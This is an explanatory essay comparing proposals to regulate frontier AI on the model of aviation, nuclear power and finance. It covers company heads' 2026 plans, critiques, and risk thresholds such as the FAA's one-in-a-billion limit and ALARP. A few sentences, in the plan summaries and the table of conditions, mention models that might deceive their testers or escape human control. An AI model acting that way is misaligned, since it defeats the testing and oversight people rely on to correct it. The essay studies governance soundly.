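# Regulating frontier AI on the model of aviation, nuclear power and finance

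## What the proposal says, and who governs aviation, nuclear power and finance

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A small number of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models write software and help with research in fields from biology to law. The same abilities make them dangerous, because a model that finds security holes for a computer network's owner can also find them for an intruder. Many people, including the heads of those three companies, now want society to govern frontier AI roughly as it governs aviation, nuclear power or finance. These industries are safety-critical, meaning that a single failure can kill many people or do comparable damage to society.

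Aviation, nuclear power and finance are governed through three layers. The cultural layer consists of the habits, norms and incentives that shape how pilots, reactor operators and bank risk managers treat danger at work. The institutional layer consists of bodies that an industry sets up or pays for, which set standards for its members and check them. The governmental layer consists of laws and the public agencies that license, inspect and punish. The proposal is to build all three for frontier AI at once, on the view that no single layer is enough.

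Each layer has a weakness. An engineer inside a company often sees a problem before anyone else does, but the company pays the engineer and sets the launch date. An industry body can hire people who understand the technology and can compare the companies it checks, but those companies fund it. A government agency can keep a product off the market, but it moves slowly and usually knows less about the product than the maker does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concedes both points about government in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay in favor of binding regulation. He writes that regulators often lack the information to make the right trade-offs, and that an AI system can go from a toy to something of national importance in the years Congress can take to act. The hope is that one layer will catch what another misses, but that only works if the same pressure,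 such as a race to release first, does not weaken them all at once.

### Suleyman's containment

This idea has no founding text. Parts of it appear in different places, often from people who were thinking about one industry. An early example, the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022), recommended that AI teams borrow both a cultural measure and a governmental one from aviation. The cultural measure was crew resource management, the training in communication and teamwork that flight crews have to take. The governmental one was aviation's body of regulation and technical standards.

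The fullest early statement came from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft's AI division. His 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, written with the journalist Michael Bhaskar, called for the "containment" of AI. By this he mostly means keeping society in control of the technology, rather than sealing it off. *Containment for AI* (2024) describes "interlinked and mutually reinforcing technical, cultural, legal, and political mechanisms" for doing so. It says that regulation, technical safety work, new forms of company ownership and new kinds of accountability are all necessary, but that none is sufficient.

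When his book came out, Mustafa Suleyman used airliners as an example of successful regulation. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, he called today's aircraft "unbelievably safe" and credited "an extremely strict licensing regime". Taken alone, that is a case for regulation by the state, and Suleyman did want governments to license powerful AI systems. But he was much less comfortable with the precedent in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), an extract from the book that appeared the same week. To the familiar argument that governments have already done this with cars, planes and medicines, he answered, "If only it were that simple." He argued that regulators write rules for dangers they can anticipate, and that these rules do not stop determined wrongdoers or accidents. The rules also leave in place the enormous financial rewards for pressing ahead,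 and every government that wants to restrain the technology also wants its own country to lead in it. Suleyman concluded that governments cannot do the job without private companies, and that the companies will need different incentives.

The interview and the extract show how loosely people use the aviation comparison. In them, one man cited aircraft as proof that licensing works and, within days, warned against assuming that what worked for planes will work for AI. The two positions are compatible if licensing is one part of what made flying safe. He did not try to show how much of that safety is due to licensing and how much to the airlines, manufacturers and crews.

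His book ends with ten steps, which can be sorted by layer. Several are for the state. Governments should build technology and set standards themselves, sign treaties, and slow development where they can, perhaps with export controls. The cultural steps are that critics of AI should work on it and that the people who build it should be committed to containing it. Audits of safety measures and companies that tie profit to a wider purpose are closest to the institutional layer, but no step closely matches an industry body that polices its own members. Two steps fall outside the three layers, a large program of technical safety research and a popular movement to demand containment. The last step, coherence, is to make the others work together so that they don't become competing programs with gaps between them.

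Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, who reviewed the book in *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology), found many of these steps naive. Suleyman wants an "Apollo program" for AI safety. They called landing on the moon a daunting problem but an international AI safety program a "wicked" one, and likened the difference to that between reaching the moon and ending poverty. They also doubted that any country or international body could detect dangerous AI development around the world. They were less critical of the steps on states and treaties, since legislators in Europe and the United States had started on something similar. Their criticism weakens the case for a plan of this scale more than it weakens the idea that the controls should support one another, though a reader could fairly ask who is supposed to carry out each of the ten steps. Aviation, nuclear power and finance are attractive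 models partly because named bodies with staff and budgets carry out their controls.

### Three company heads and three regulators

By the summer of 2026 the heads of the leading companies were naming such bodies. Fears about cyberattacks had already led the US government to improvise two interventions, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* recounted. In the first, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access made Anthropic withdraw two models for a time. In the second, OpenAI agreed to give GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners first.

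Within about five weeks, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and all three pointed to existing regulators to show how this might work, though they chose different regulators for different purposes. The three men signed nothing together, although people often describe the plans as an agreement.

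Amodei chose aviation. He thinks current AI is best compared to cars, airplanes or drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, can refuse approval, and he wants the government to have the same power over AI models. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Either a federal agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects could run the tests, so even the most state-centered of the three plans has room for an institutional layer.

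Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on July 14, proposes a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the federal government would oversee the body. Testing would be voluntary at first and compulsory later. Hassabis wants industry funding because testing frontier models takes a great deal of computing power and scarce, expensive experts. He also wants a body that can update its tests perhaps every quarter. The definition of frontier AI would change with the technology, because a model would count as "Frontier-class" when it reached certain scores on tests that the body chose and revised. Amodei would instead set the threshold by the computing power that goes into a model.

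Altman's main model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and his concern is with relations between countries. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that he said in February 2026 that the world may need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI and respond quickly when circumstances change. He developed the idea in the Financial Times on July 1. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, give access to the technology to countries and companies that follow them, and "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". He also mentioned global aviation rules and international financial standards. The IAEA matters to him because it dates from 1957, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear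 arsenals, which suggests that rivals can govern a dangerous technology together.

The word "nuclear" therefore means different things in different proposals. Altman uses it for an arrangement among states. Amodei uses it for a later stage, perhaps not far off, when the strongest AI systems might resemble weapons material more than airplanes and call for harsher measures than he proposes now. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson resigned from OpenAI that autumn with an essay saying that AI labs should run like nuclear plants, a comparison with how people operate a reactor. Treaty inspectors, guards on plutonium stocks and control-room operators do very different jobs, so agreeing that AI needs "nuclear-style" rules leaves open which rules it needs.

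The three executives also disagree about who should decide whether a model can be released. Amodei would give the government the power to block a release from the start, while Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's plan with one that OpenAI published eight days earlier, which gives its evaluator no power to block a release. The finance model has made the most progress so far. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Suleyman both endorsed Hassabis's idea within days, according to Fortune (2026). On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described as modeled on FINRA. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority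 for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report of the body's intended name.

Opponents raise two objections. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dismissed the idea of a regulatory agency as "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. He argued that models would queue for approval while China moved ahead without the same constraints, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Other critics worry about who is asking for regulation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that startups lack to get through a complicated certification process. These critics fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. The two objections partly conflict, since Sacks expects the rules to hurt American AI companies and the other critics expect them to protect the biggest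 ones. Both could be right if the rules slowed everyone down but slowed newcomers most.

None of the three plans is a full three-layer proposal. They deal mostly with testing and release, which is work for agencies and industry bodies, and contain little about how people inside the companies behave. Hassabis comes closest when he asks companies to vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research. The three-layer idea is a composite of Suleyman's list, the executives' plans and the way the older industries work.

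### Who acts in each layer

The bodies that follow are American, because the executives wrote mainly about American rules and institutions.

In aviation, the cultural layer is the daily practice of manufacturers and airlines. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes how manufacturers check quality throughout production, while airlines routinely inspect their aircraft and keep a detailed maintenance log for each one. These routines rest on safety culture, the degree to which an organization puts safety ahead of output and schedule in practice. The National Academies acknowledge a tension, since an airline has to make money to survive but can be completely safe only by not flying. The institutional layer includes industry safety teams. The best known is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which airlines, manufacturers and unions study safety data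 with the government and agree on remedies. The FAA writes the rules and certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots. A separate federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot impose them. It keeps its fact-finding apart from questions of legal liability, which The National once recommended for cybersecurity. According to the FAA, the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. But in January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

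Nuclear power depends first on the culture of each plant, such as whether operators follow procedure on a quiet night shift and whether a technician reports a mistake that nobody else noticed. Electricity companies founded the industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its teams visit member plants and judge how well they run. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses reactors, inspects them and can order them to shut down. The IAEA, Altman's model, has no part in licensing American plants.

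The IAEA has recorded more than 19,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and two accidents at the top level of its severity scale, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is roughly one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, or about one every 20 to 25 years with more than 400 reactors in operation, although two accidents are too few to support a firm rate. Neither happened at a plant overseen by the NRC and INPO. The NRC found no detectable health effects from the accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious at an American commercial plant.

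Banks have risk departments, whose staff assess the risks that traders and lenders want to take and set limits on them. Their power to refuse depends as much on the bank's culture as on their formal authority. FINRA regulates brokers. It writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members fund it through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, oversees FINRA and also polices the markets directly. Banking has its own public supervisors, mainly the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. FINRA does not supervise ordinary bank lending, so a "FINRA for AI" would copy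 only one part of financial regulation.

Finance lacks a safety record comparable to those of aviation and nuclear power. Many savings institutions failed in the 1980s, the 2008 crisis spread from American mortgages to the world economy, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in two days in March 2023. Risk departments, an industry regulator and several federal agencies all existed in 2008, so an industry can have all three layers and still fail badly.

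## Testing whether the comparison holds

Judging one borrowed tool at a time is more useful than asking whether AI is "like" aviation, because it is like aviation in some ways and unlike it in others. Copying the outline of an older industry's regime also guarantees little, since finance failed in 2008 with all three layers in place. The tool has to be specific enough to check, such as "the power to refuse approval to a new model" rather than "an FAA for AI". The next step is to list the conditions that made the tool work in its original industry, then check whether each one holds for AI and, if one doesn't, whether something else could replace it.

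*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) follows roughly this procedure for a single tool, insurance. Insurance can make companies more careful, because insurers inspect them and charge more for risk, but it also lets companies pass on the cost of their mistakes. Trout first asks why AI companies might take too little care. One reason is that they could never pay for a true catastrophe, so the threat of paying doesn't fully deter them. Trout then asks whether insurers would be able and willing to correct this, and concludes that a narrow insurance requirement could do a lot if it covered only catastrophes, through a specialized insurer that the AI companies own together. A broad requirement would be the worse choice. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, which is a reason to read the favorable conclusion with some care, although the company did not fund the research.

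The procedure can also be applied to INPO, the body through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. After Three Mile Island, Trout writes, the operators understood that they were "hostages of each other", since an accident at the worst plant would turn the public against all of them. The industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums. INPO is also backed by a federal regulator that can revoke licenses. For frontier AI, the shared danger is plausible but the industry has not experienced it, no insurer has a comparable role, and a standing federal power to block a model has only been proposed.

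Discouragingly, a legal duty to share the cost of a major accident was evidently not enough to make American operators police themselves. A 1975 change in the law already required every operator to contribute to that cost, whichever plant had the accident, yet they set up no effective self-policing body until an accident happened.

### Eight conditions in four industries

Eight conditions explain much of why the regulatory tools of aviation, nuclear power and finance work where they do. The entries are broad judgments, and specialists would want to qualify most of them.

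| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Finance | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition of failure | Yes: a crash, or the loss of a function the aircraft needs | Yes: damage to the reactor core or a release of radiation | Partly: a bankruptcy is clear, a fragile system is not | No: experts dispute which harms count and how to test for them |
| Measurable failure rate | Yes, for parts and for whole fleets | Partly: engineers calculate it, since severe accidents are rare | Partly: good data on ordinary losses, little on crises | Only for minor errors |
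| Stable product | Yes: a design flies for decades | Yes: a reactor runs for decades | Partly: firms keep inventing products | No: new models arrive within months |
| Few operators | Few makers of large airliners, many airlines | Yes | A few giant banks, thousands of smaller firms | Few developers at the frontier, others months behind |
| Physical chokepoint | Aircraft and airports | Reactors and enriched uranium | None | Chips and data centers for training, none for copying |
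| Frequent small accidents to learn from | Yes | Yes | Yes, though small losses can be a poor guide to crises | Yes, though nobody knows how well they foreshadow disasters |
| Firms that suffer for each other's failures | Partly: passengers stay away after crashes | Yes, strongly | Yes: panic spreads from bank to bank | Probably, but no disaster has tested it |
| Deliberate adversaries | Yes, mostly a matter for separate security rules | Yes, mostly a matter for guards and controls on material | Yes, constantly: fraud and money laundering | Yes: people who misuse or steal models, and possibly models that deceive their testers |

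An airworthiness certificate needs a definition of failure, a way to measure it and a design that doesn't change. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that in aviation, a function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. It adds that no commercial crash on record has resulted from a failure of software certified under DO-178, aviation's software standard. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are consistent with that claim because the flight control software did what its designers had specified, and the specification was wrong. So even in aviation, measurement only protects against failures that somebody has thought to define. The problem is worse for AI because nobody has written a full specification of how a model should behave, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that what an AI test should measure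 is more contested than an airworthiness standard.

Adversaries also make measurement harder because, unlike a worn aircraft bearing, an attacker looks for the weakest point and tries something else when the first attempt fails. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which draws lessons from several industries for outside audits of AI companies, discusses penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to break into its own systems. If the experts get in easily, the defenses are weak, but if they fail, a government's hackers might still succeed. Similarly, when testers check whether a model would help with a cyberattack, a bad result is informative, but a good one covers only what they managed to try.

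Of the three industries, finance looks most like AI. Its products change, its worst failures are rare and hard to define, and it deals with fraudsters every day. Its regulators therefore rely less on certifying products and more on watching firms. For instance, they make banks keep capital in reserve and test on paper whether a bank would survive a crash. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes borrowing the buffers, stress tests and coordinated emergency responses that regulators built after 2008, "with explicit translation". But finance also has the worst record of the three, which is a problem for anyone who favors the comparison because flying is safe.

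Any tool that relies on an industry to police itself depends on whether companies suffer for each other's failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* offers the Chinese milk scandal of 2008 as a parallel. Thousands of babies went to hospital after a producer sold formula contaminated with melamine, and consumers distrusted Chinese milk in general for at least a decade. AI users might likewise distrust the whole industry, or they might switch to a competitor. Trout thinks the public can compare the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly well, which suggests that a company's routine errors mostly hurt that company. A rare disaster is more likely to hurt every company, but the evidence for this comes from nuclear power, since AI had produced no such disaster when Trout wrote.

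### Earlier comparisons

Others drew these parallels well before the company heads did. *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing that Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute wrote for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, compared AI with a wide range of industries, including medicine, food and energy. It matched four kinds of harm with tools already in use. Limits on radiation exposure address harm in the supply chain by protecting workers at nuclear sites. Requiring drug companies to show evidence of safety before they sell a product addresses accidents, and requiring banks to know their customers addresses misuse such as money laundering. The fourth kind is systemic harm, where everything works as intended and society still suffers. The briefing's example was greenhouse gas from power generation, which the energy regulator tackles with schemes for renewable power.

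The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that the novelty of AI was no reason to delay regulating it. None of the industries it examined treated voluntary self-regulation as sufficient, and effective regulators had legal powers, information and money. Its figures show that funding for AI oversight lagged behind. In 2022 Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had about £140 million a year and 1,270 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation had about £90 million and 671 staff. The government had promised its new Frontier AI Taskforce a one-off £100 million over 18 months.

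The institute said it was not judging how well the tools worked, and matching harms to tools can't show that. A drug regulator can demand evidence before sale because drug trials have fairly well-agreed endpoints. Most AI tests don't, so an AI regulator would learn less from making the same demand.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how scholars have used nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that were mainly about AI governance or AI risk and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. Hatz then followed up reference lists and excluded works that made no recommendations or barely engaged with nuclear history, which left 43 works.

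These studies address four problem areas. Some examine the early years of a powerful technology, such as physicists' attempts to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb. Others cover strategy between rival states. One of these adapts Cold War deterrence to AI, with each country able to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Many propose international institutions or agreements, often with the IAEA in mind. A newer group covers domestic safety regulation and draws on nuclear power, aviation and finance for ways to manage risk, supervise companies, assign liability and report incidents. Hatz describes this newer group as quite optimistic.

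The main finding is that an analogy can be useful even when the policy tool doesn't transfer to AI. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how AI rivalry differs. It also supplies warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control and failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in the American lead. Finally, it widens the range of options people consider, because an international monopoly over dangerous AI sounds less outlandish once they know that governments seriously discussed one for atomic energy.

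This defends studying nuclear history better than it defends copying nuclear rules. Hatz's selection method probably left out people who think the analogy is useless, and counting the ways scholars use an analogy can't show that their lessons are right. Hatz also reports scholars' cautions that the nuclear age is a sample of one and that the historical record may be biased. Nobody can rerun the period without Hiroshima or the IAEA to see what difference each made. Domestic regulation offers more to compare, with several industries, many countries and decades of rule changes. But better engineering and better rules often arrived together, which makes it hard to say how much each improved safety.

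### What the differences rule out

Many critics start from the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* considers this so fundamental that it calls basing AI policy on the nuclear analogy "conceptually flawed". The point also applies to aviation, where a regulator can decide whether an airliner does its one job safely. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and the same ability is harmless in one and dangerous in another. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing email to steal someone's password. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker has that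 information. They conclude that the main defenses belong in email filters, browsers and staff training rather than in the model.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) replies that AI's harms do differ from plane crashes, but that the reason for regulating is the same, to prevent irreparable damage before it spreads. That supports regulating AI but doesn't show that aviation's tools would work. Finance provides a better reply, because money can also be used for almost anything. A bank often can't tell from one transfer whether it pays for a car or a crime, so regulators make banks identify their customers and watch for suspicious patterns. AI companies could do much the same with their users. AI's generality therefore rules out a single certificate that a model is safe for every use, but not customer checks, inspections of the company itself, or tests for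 a few named dangers, like the four in Amodei's plan.

The ease of copying software is a bigger problem, at least for the nuclear comparison. Controls on nuclear weapons work, as far as they do, because a bomb needs material that is hard to make. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that the line between peaceful and military use is also fairly clear. A power plant can run without bomb-grade enrichment or plutonium reprocessing, so countries can agree to do without them. AI has no such line, and Kapoor and Narayanan add in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that it has no equivalent of uranium either. Publicly available models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download and run, are at most a few months behind the frontier. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to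 restrict those models and also control who can use the companies' services.

Supporters of licensing answer that computer chips are the chokepoint. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments could soon require approval for frontier training runs and deny large concentrations of advanced chips to companies that break the rules. Hatz reports that advocates of chip controls acknowledge that chips would be harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that nothing in the nuclear field corresponds to the release of a trained model.

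A government can use chips to exert some control over who makes a frontier model, but little over who runs a copy. An aviation regulator can ground every aircraft of a faulty type, but nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can still withdraw it, as Anthropic did with two models after the Commerce Department's order. Regulators could therefore still license closed frontier models and order their withdrawal, though the value of doing so depends on how quickly others catch up. Even Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

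The pace of AI development is mainly a problem for slow procedures. Certifying a new airliner takes years, while a frontier model can be out of date in months, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls an audit before release "a moving target". In *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, warns more broadly that regulators who face a hard new problem tend to solve a familiar one instead. Its example is Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which made someone walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-powered vehicle with a red flag. The rule suited the danger of a bolting horse, which engines didn't pose. It also kept people from learning how fast the vehicles could go, and AEI claims, without giving figures, that many more people came to harm as a result once Parliament repealed the rule in 1896.

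The red flag is a good argument against building a rule around an older machine, but a much weaker one against institutions that revise their rules as they learn, which Hassabis has in mind when he asks for tests that could change every quarter. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes a similar lesson from safety engineering, where continuous checks handle changing systems better than one-off certificates. The speed of AI development rules out any approval process that takes longer than the product's useful life, and it makes it a bad idea to write detailed technical requirements into a statute. It does little to weaken incident reporting or inspections of how a company makes decisions.

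Nuclear technology also began under state control, and after Hiroshima its destructive power was clear. Private companies develop frontier AI, and the scholars Hatz reviewed repeatedly observe that there is no comparable agreement about its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophes offer neither past cases nor a precise model from which to estimate their probability, whereas an insurer can use past car accidents and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. As a result, forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

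Private ownership is hardly an objection to comparing AI with aviation or finance, since airlines, aircraft makers and banks are mostly private too. It does count against comparisons with the atomic bomb. The disagreement about risk is a more serious obstacle. Trout argues that AI companies can organize before a disaster even though the nuclear industry waited for one, but companies that doubt a disaster will come have little reason to. A legal limit on risk will be hard to set while experts disagree about how large the risk is. A treaty may be harder still. One work in Hatz's review argues that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. The comparison works much better for tools that gather evidence, because people who disagree about a danger can both want to learn more about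 it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support incident reporting, transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers, however AI develops.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue more broadly that AI doesn't need an exceptional regime. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and stayed under human control. A new AI method can appear suddenly, but companies still have to build products from it, and people have to change how they work. Electric generators made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned their factories around them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm, and for good reason. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, did well in internal tests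 but missed two thirds of cases in practice. On this view, society has time to adapt, and regulators should concentrate on how people use AI in medicine, transport or banking.

Narayanan and Kapoor still borrow from other industries. For accidents, they think AI should be compared to nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not power stations, whose accidents hurt people nearby. They also favor audits, fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers such as the curbs on trading that followed the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. They oppose licenses to build or distribute powerful models and want governments to invest in resilience instead, which means strengthening the places an attack would hit, for example by securing hospital computers and screening orders for synthetic biological material.

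Critics have mostly accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument and disputed their argument about safety. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035 but that the real question is whether AI will change what it means to be human. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, which could justify keeping some products off the market. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to Thompson and concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt a technology. Their case on misuse therefore depends not on slow adoption but on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on how much governments spend on defense.

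According to the same essay, an intervention is more extraordinary if it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Aircraft certification also acts in advance, but it restricts the company whose aircraft might crash, and it rests on a statute. By that standard, a law that let an agency block a model likely to escape human control would be fairly ordinary. Amodei's plan includes this power, but it also includes blocking a model because a terrorist might misuse it, which is more extraordinary because it restricts the company and its other customers for somebody else's crime.

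Resilience also depends on legislators finding the money and on many agencies working together and passing on warnings quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government isn't known for doing this well and has done little of it so far. If that continues, they expect governments to restrict models anyway, through measures that are more onerous and less effective.

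## Setting the limit: how much risk is tolerable

A regulator that can block an AI model needs a rule for when to do so. No airliner, reactor or bank is perfectly safe, so the agencies that oversee them have had to decide how much danger to accept, and they have often expressed this as a number. That number is a risk threshold, a probability and size of harm above which an activity may not go ahead. In practice, agencies apply their thresholds less strictly than this, and other evidence can outweigh them.

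### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulation requires only that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single fault. The numerical limits come from official guidance, which manufacturers may follow or replace with another method. The current version, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets limits according to a failure's effects. A minor failure, such as a fault that slightly adds to the crew's workload, may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 100,000 hours for a major failure and once in 10 million for a hazardous one, which might kill a few passengers. The best-known limit, about once in a billion hours, applies to a catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the aircraft.

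The limit of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that system faults should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Checking every possible failure against that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, or less than once in a billion hours. The limit therefore applies to each way of failing, not to the whole aircraft, and it rests on two rough estimates and a round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe. The agency doesn't treat it as a target for the accident rate, and can reject a design that meets it if experience suggests that the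 failure will happen.

Nobody could confirm such a low rate through test flights alone. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs that chance to be 5 percent or less, so λn must be at least about 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one in a billion, this means about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to complete the test, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

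Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the design. Suppose an aircraft can fly with either of two hydraulic systems, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. Testers can confirm that rate in 300,000 hours. If the systems fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well within the limit. But this calculation underestimates the risk if a single event can disable both systems. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the damage disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems.

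### One core melt in 10,000 reactor-years

The NRC started with the risk to people living near a plant. In 1986 it set a goal that their risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of their risk of being killed by all other accidents. A matching goal covers deaths from cancer. The NRC meant these goals to define "how safe is safe enough", according to a memo by the agency's top staff official, *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective to a Fundamental Commission Safety Goal* (Callan, 1997).

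Health goals are hard to check because the number of deaths depends on what happens after the fuel melts. An advisory committee therefore proposed a simpler benchmark of no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years, which the commissioners approved in 1990. Some people wanted to make this benchmark a full safety goal. Callan's staff saw advantages, since the public might understand it more easily, but they recommended putting off the decision. Some plants that met the health goals would have failed the stricter benchmark. A limit on core damage alone might also lead people to think that a plant had little need for a strong containment building or other protection against the consequences.

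None of these figures covers contaminated land, although Chernobyl had already shown how much that could matter. Similarly, a limit for AI that counted only deaths would miss a system that crippled a country's banks without killing anyone.

The NRC mostly uses the benchmark to judge changes to existing plants. If a change would add less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage, the agency will usually consider it without asking for the plant's total risk. If the increase is between one in a million and one in 100,000, the operator has to show that the plant's total yearly risk is below one in 10,000. The NRC wouldn't normally consider a larger increase. Yet its guidance calls the lines between these bands "intentionally blurry", because the calculations are approximate and the agency wants room for judgment. The guidance also acknowledges that nobody knows how to include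 the influence of organizational performance explicitly. The risk figure therefore leaves out much of the cultural layer, including whether people at the plant report mistakes.

A rate that sounds tiny for one reactor adds up across all of them. With about 440 reactors in the world, one event per 10,000 reactor-years means one roughly every 23 years, or about two in the 19,000 reactor-years of operation to date. Three accidents have badly damaged reactor cores at commercial power plants (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), and some early reactors had smaller fuel melts. This record is somewhat worse than the benchmark, but bad luck could easily explain the difference. If accidents struck at random at exactly the benchmark rate, the chance of three or more over the same period would be about 30 percent.

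Counting reactors instead of accidents gives five, because three melted down at Fukushima. One tsunami caused all three of those meltdowns, so they weren't independent, and the chance of about 4 percent for five or more independent events doesn't apply. The comparison also applies an American benchmark to reactors that other countries designed and regulated, so it can't show whether American plants meet it.

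AI has the same problem of scale. If each model is allowed to add a small risk, the total risk grows with the number of models. A regulator that assesses models one at a time could approve every one and still allow more total risk than the public would accept.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it has met the limit. British law adds a duty to keep reducing risk until the next improvement costs far more than it is worth. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces this principle, "as low as reasonably practicable" or ALARP, to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. In the British nuclear industry, according to the paper, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those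 limits ALARP applies, and the operator can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If a backup generator would prevent £1 million of expected harm, for example, the operator couldn't refuse it for costing £1.5 million, but probably could if it cost £100 million.

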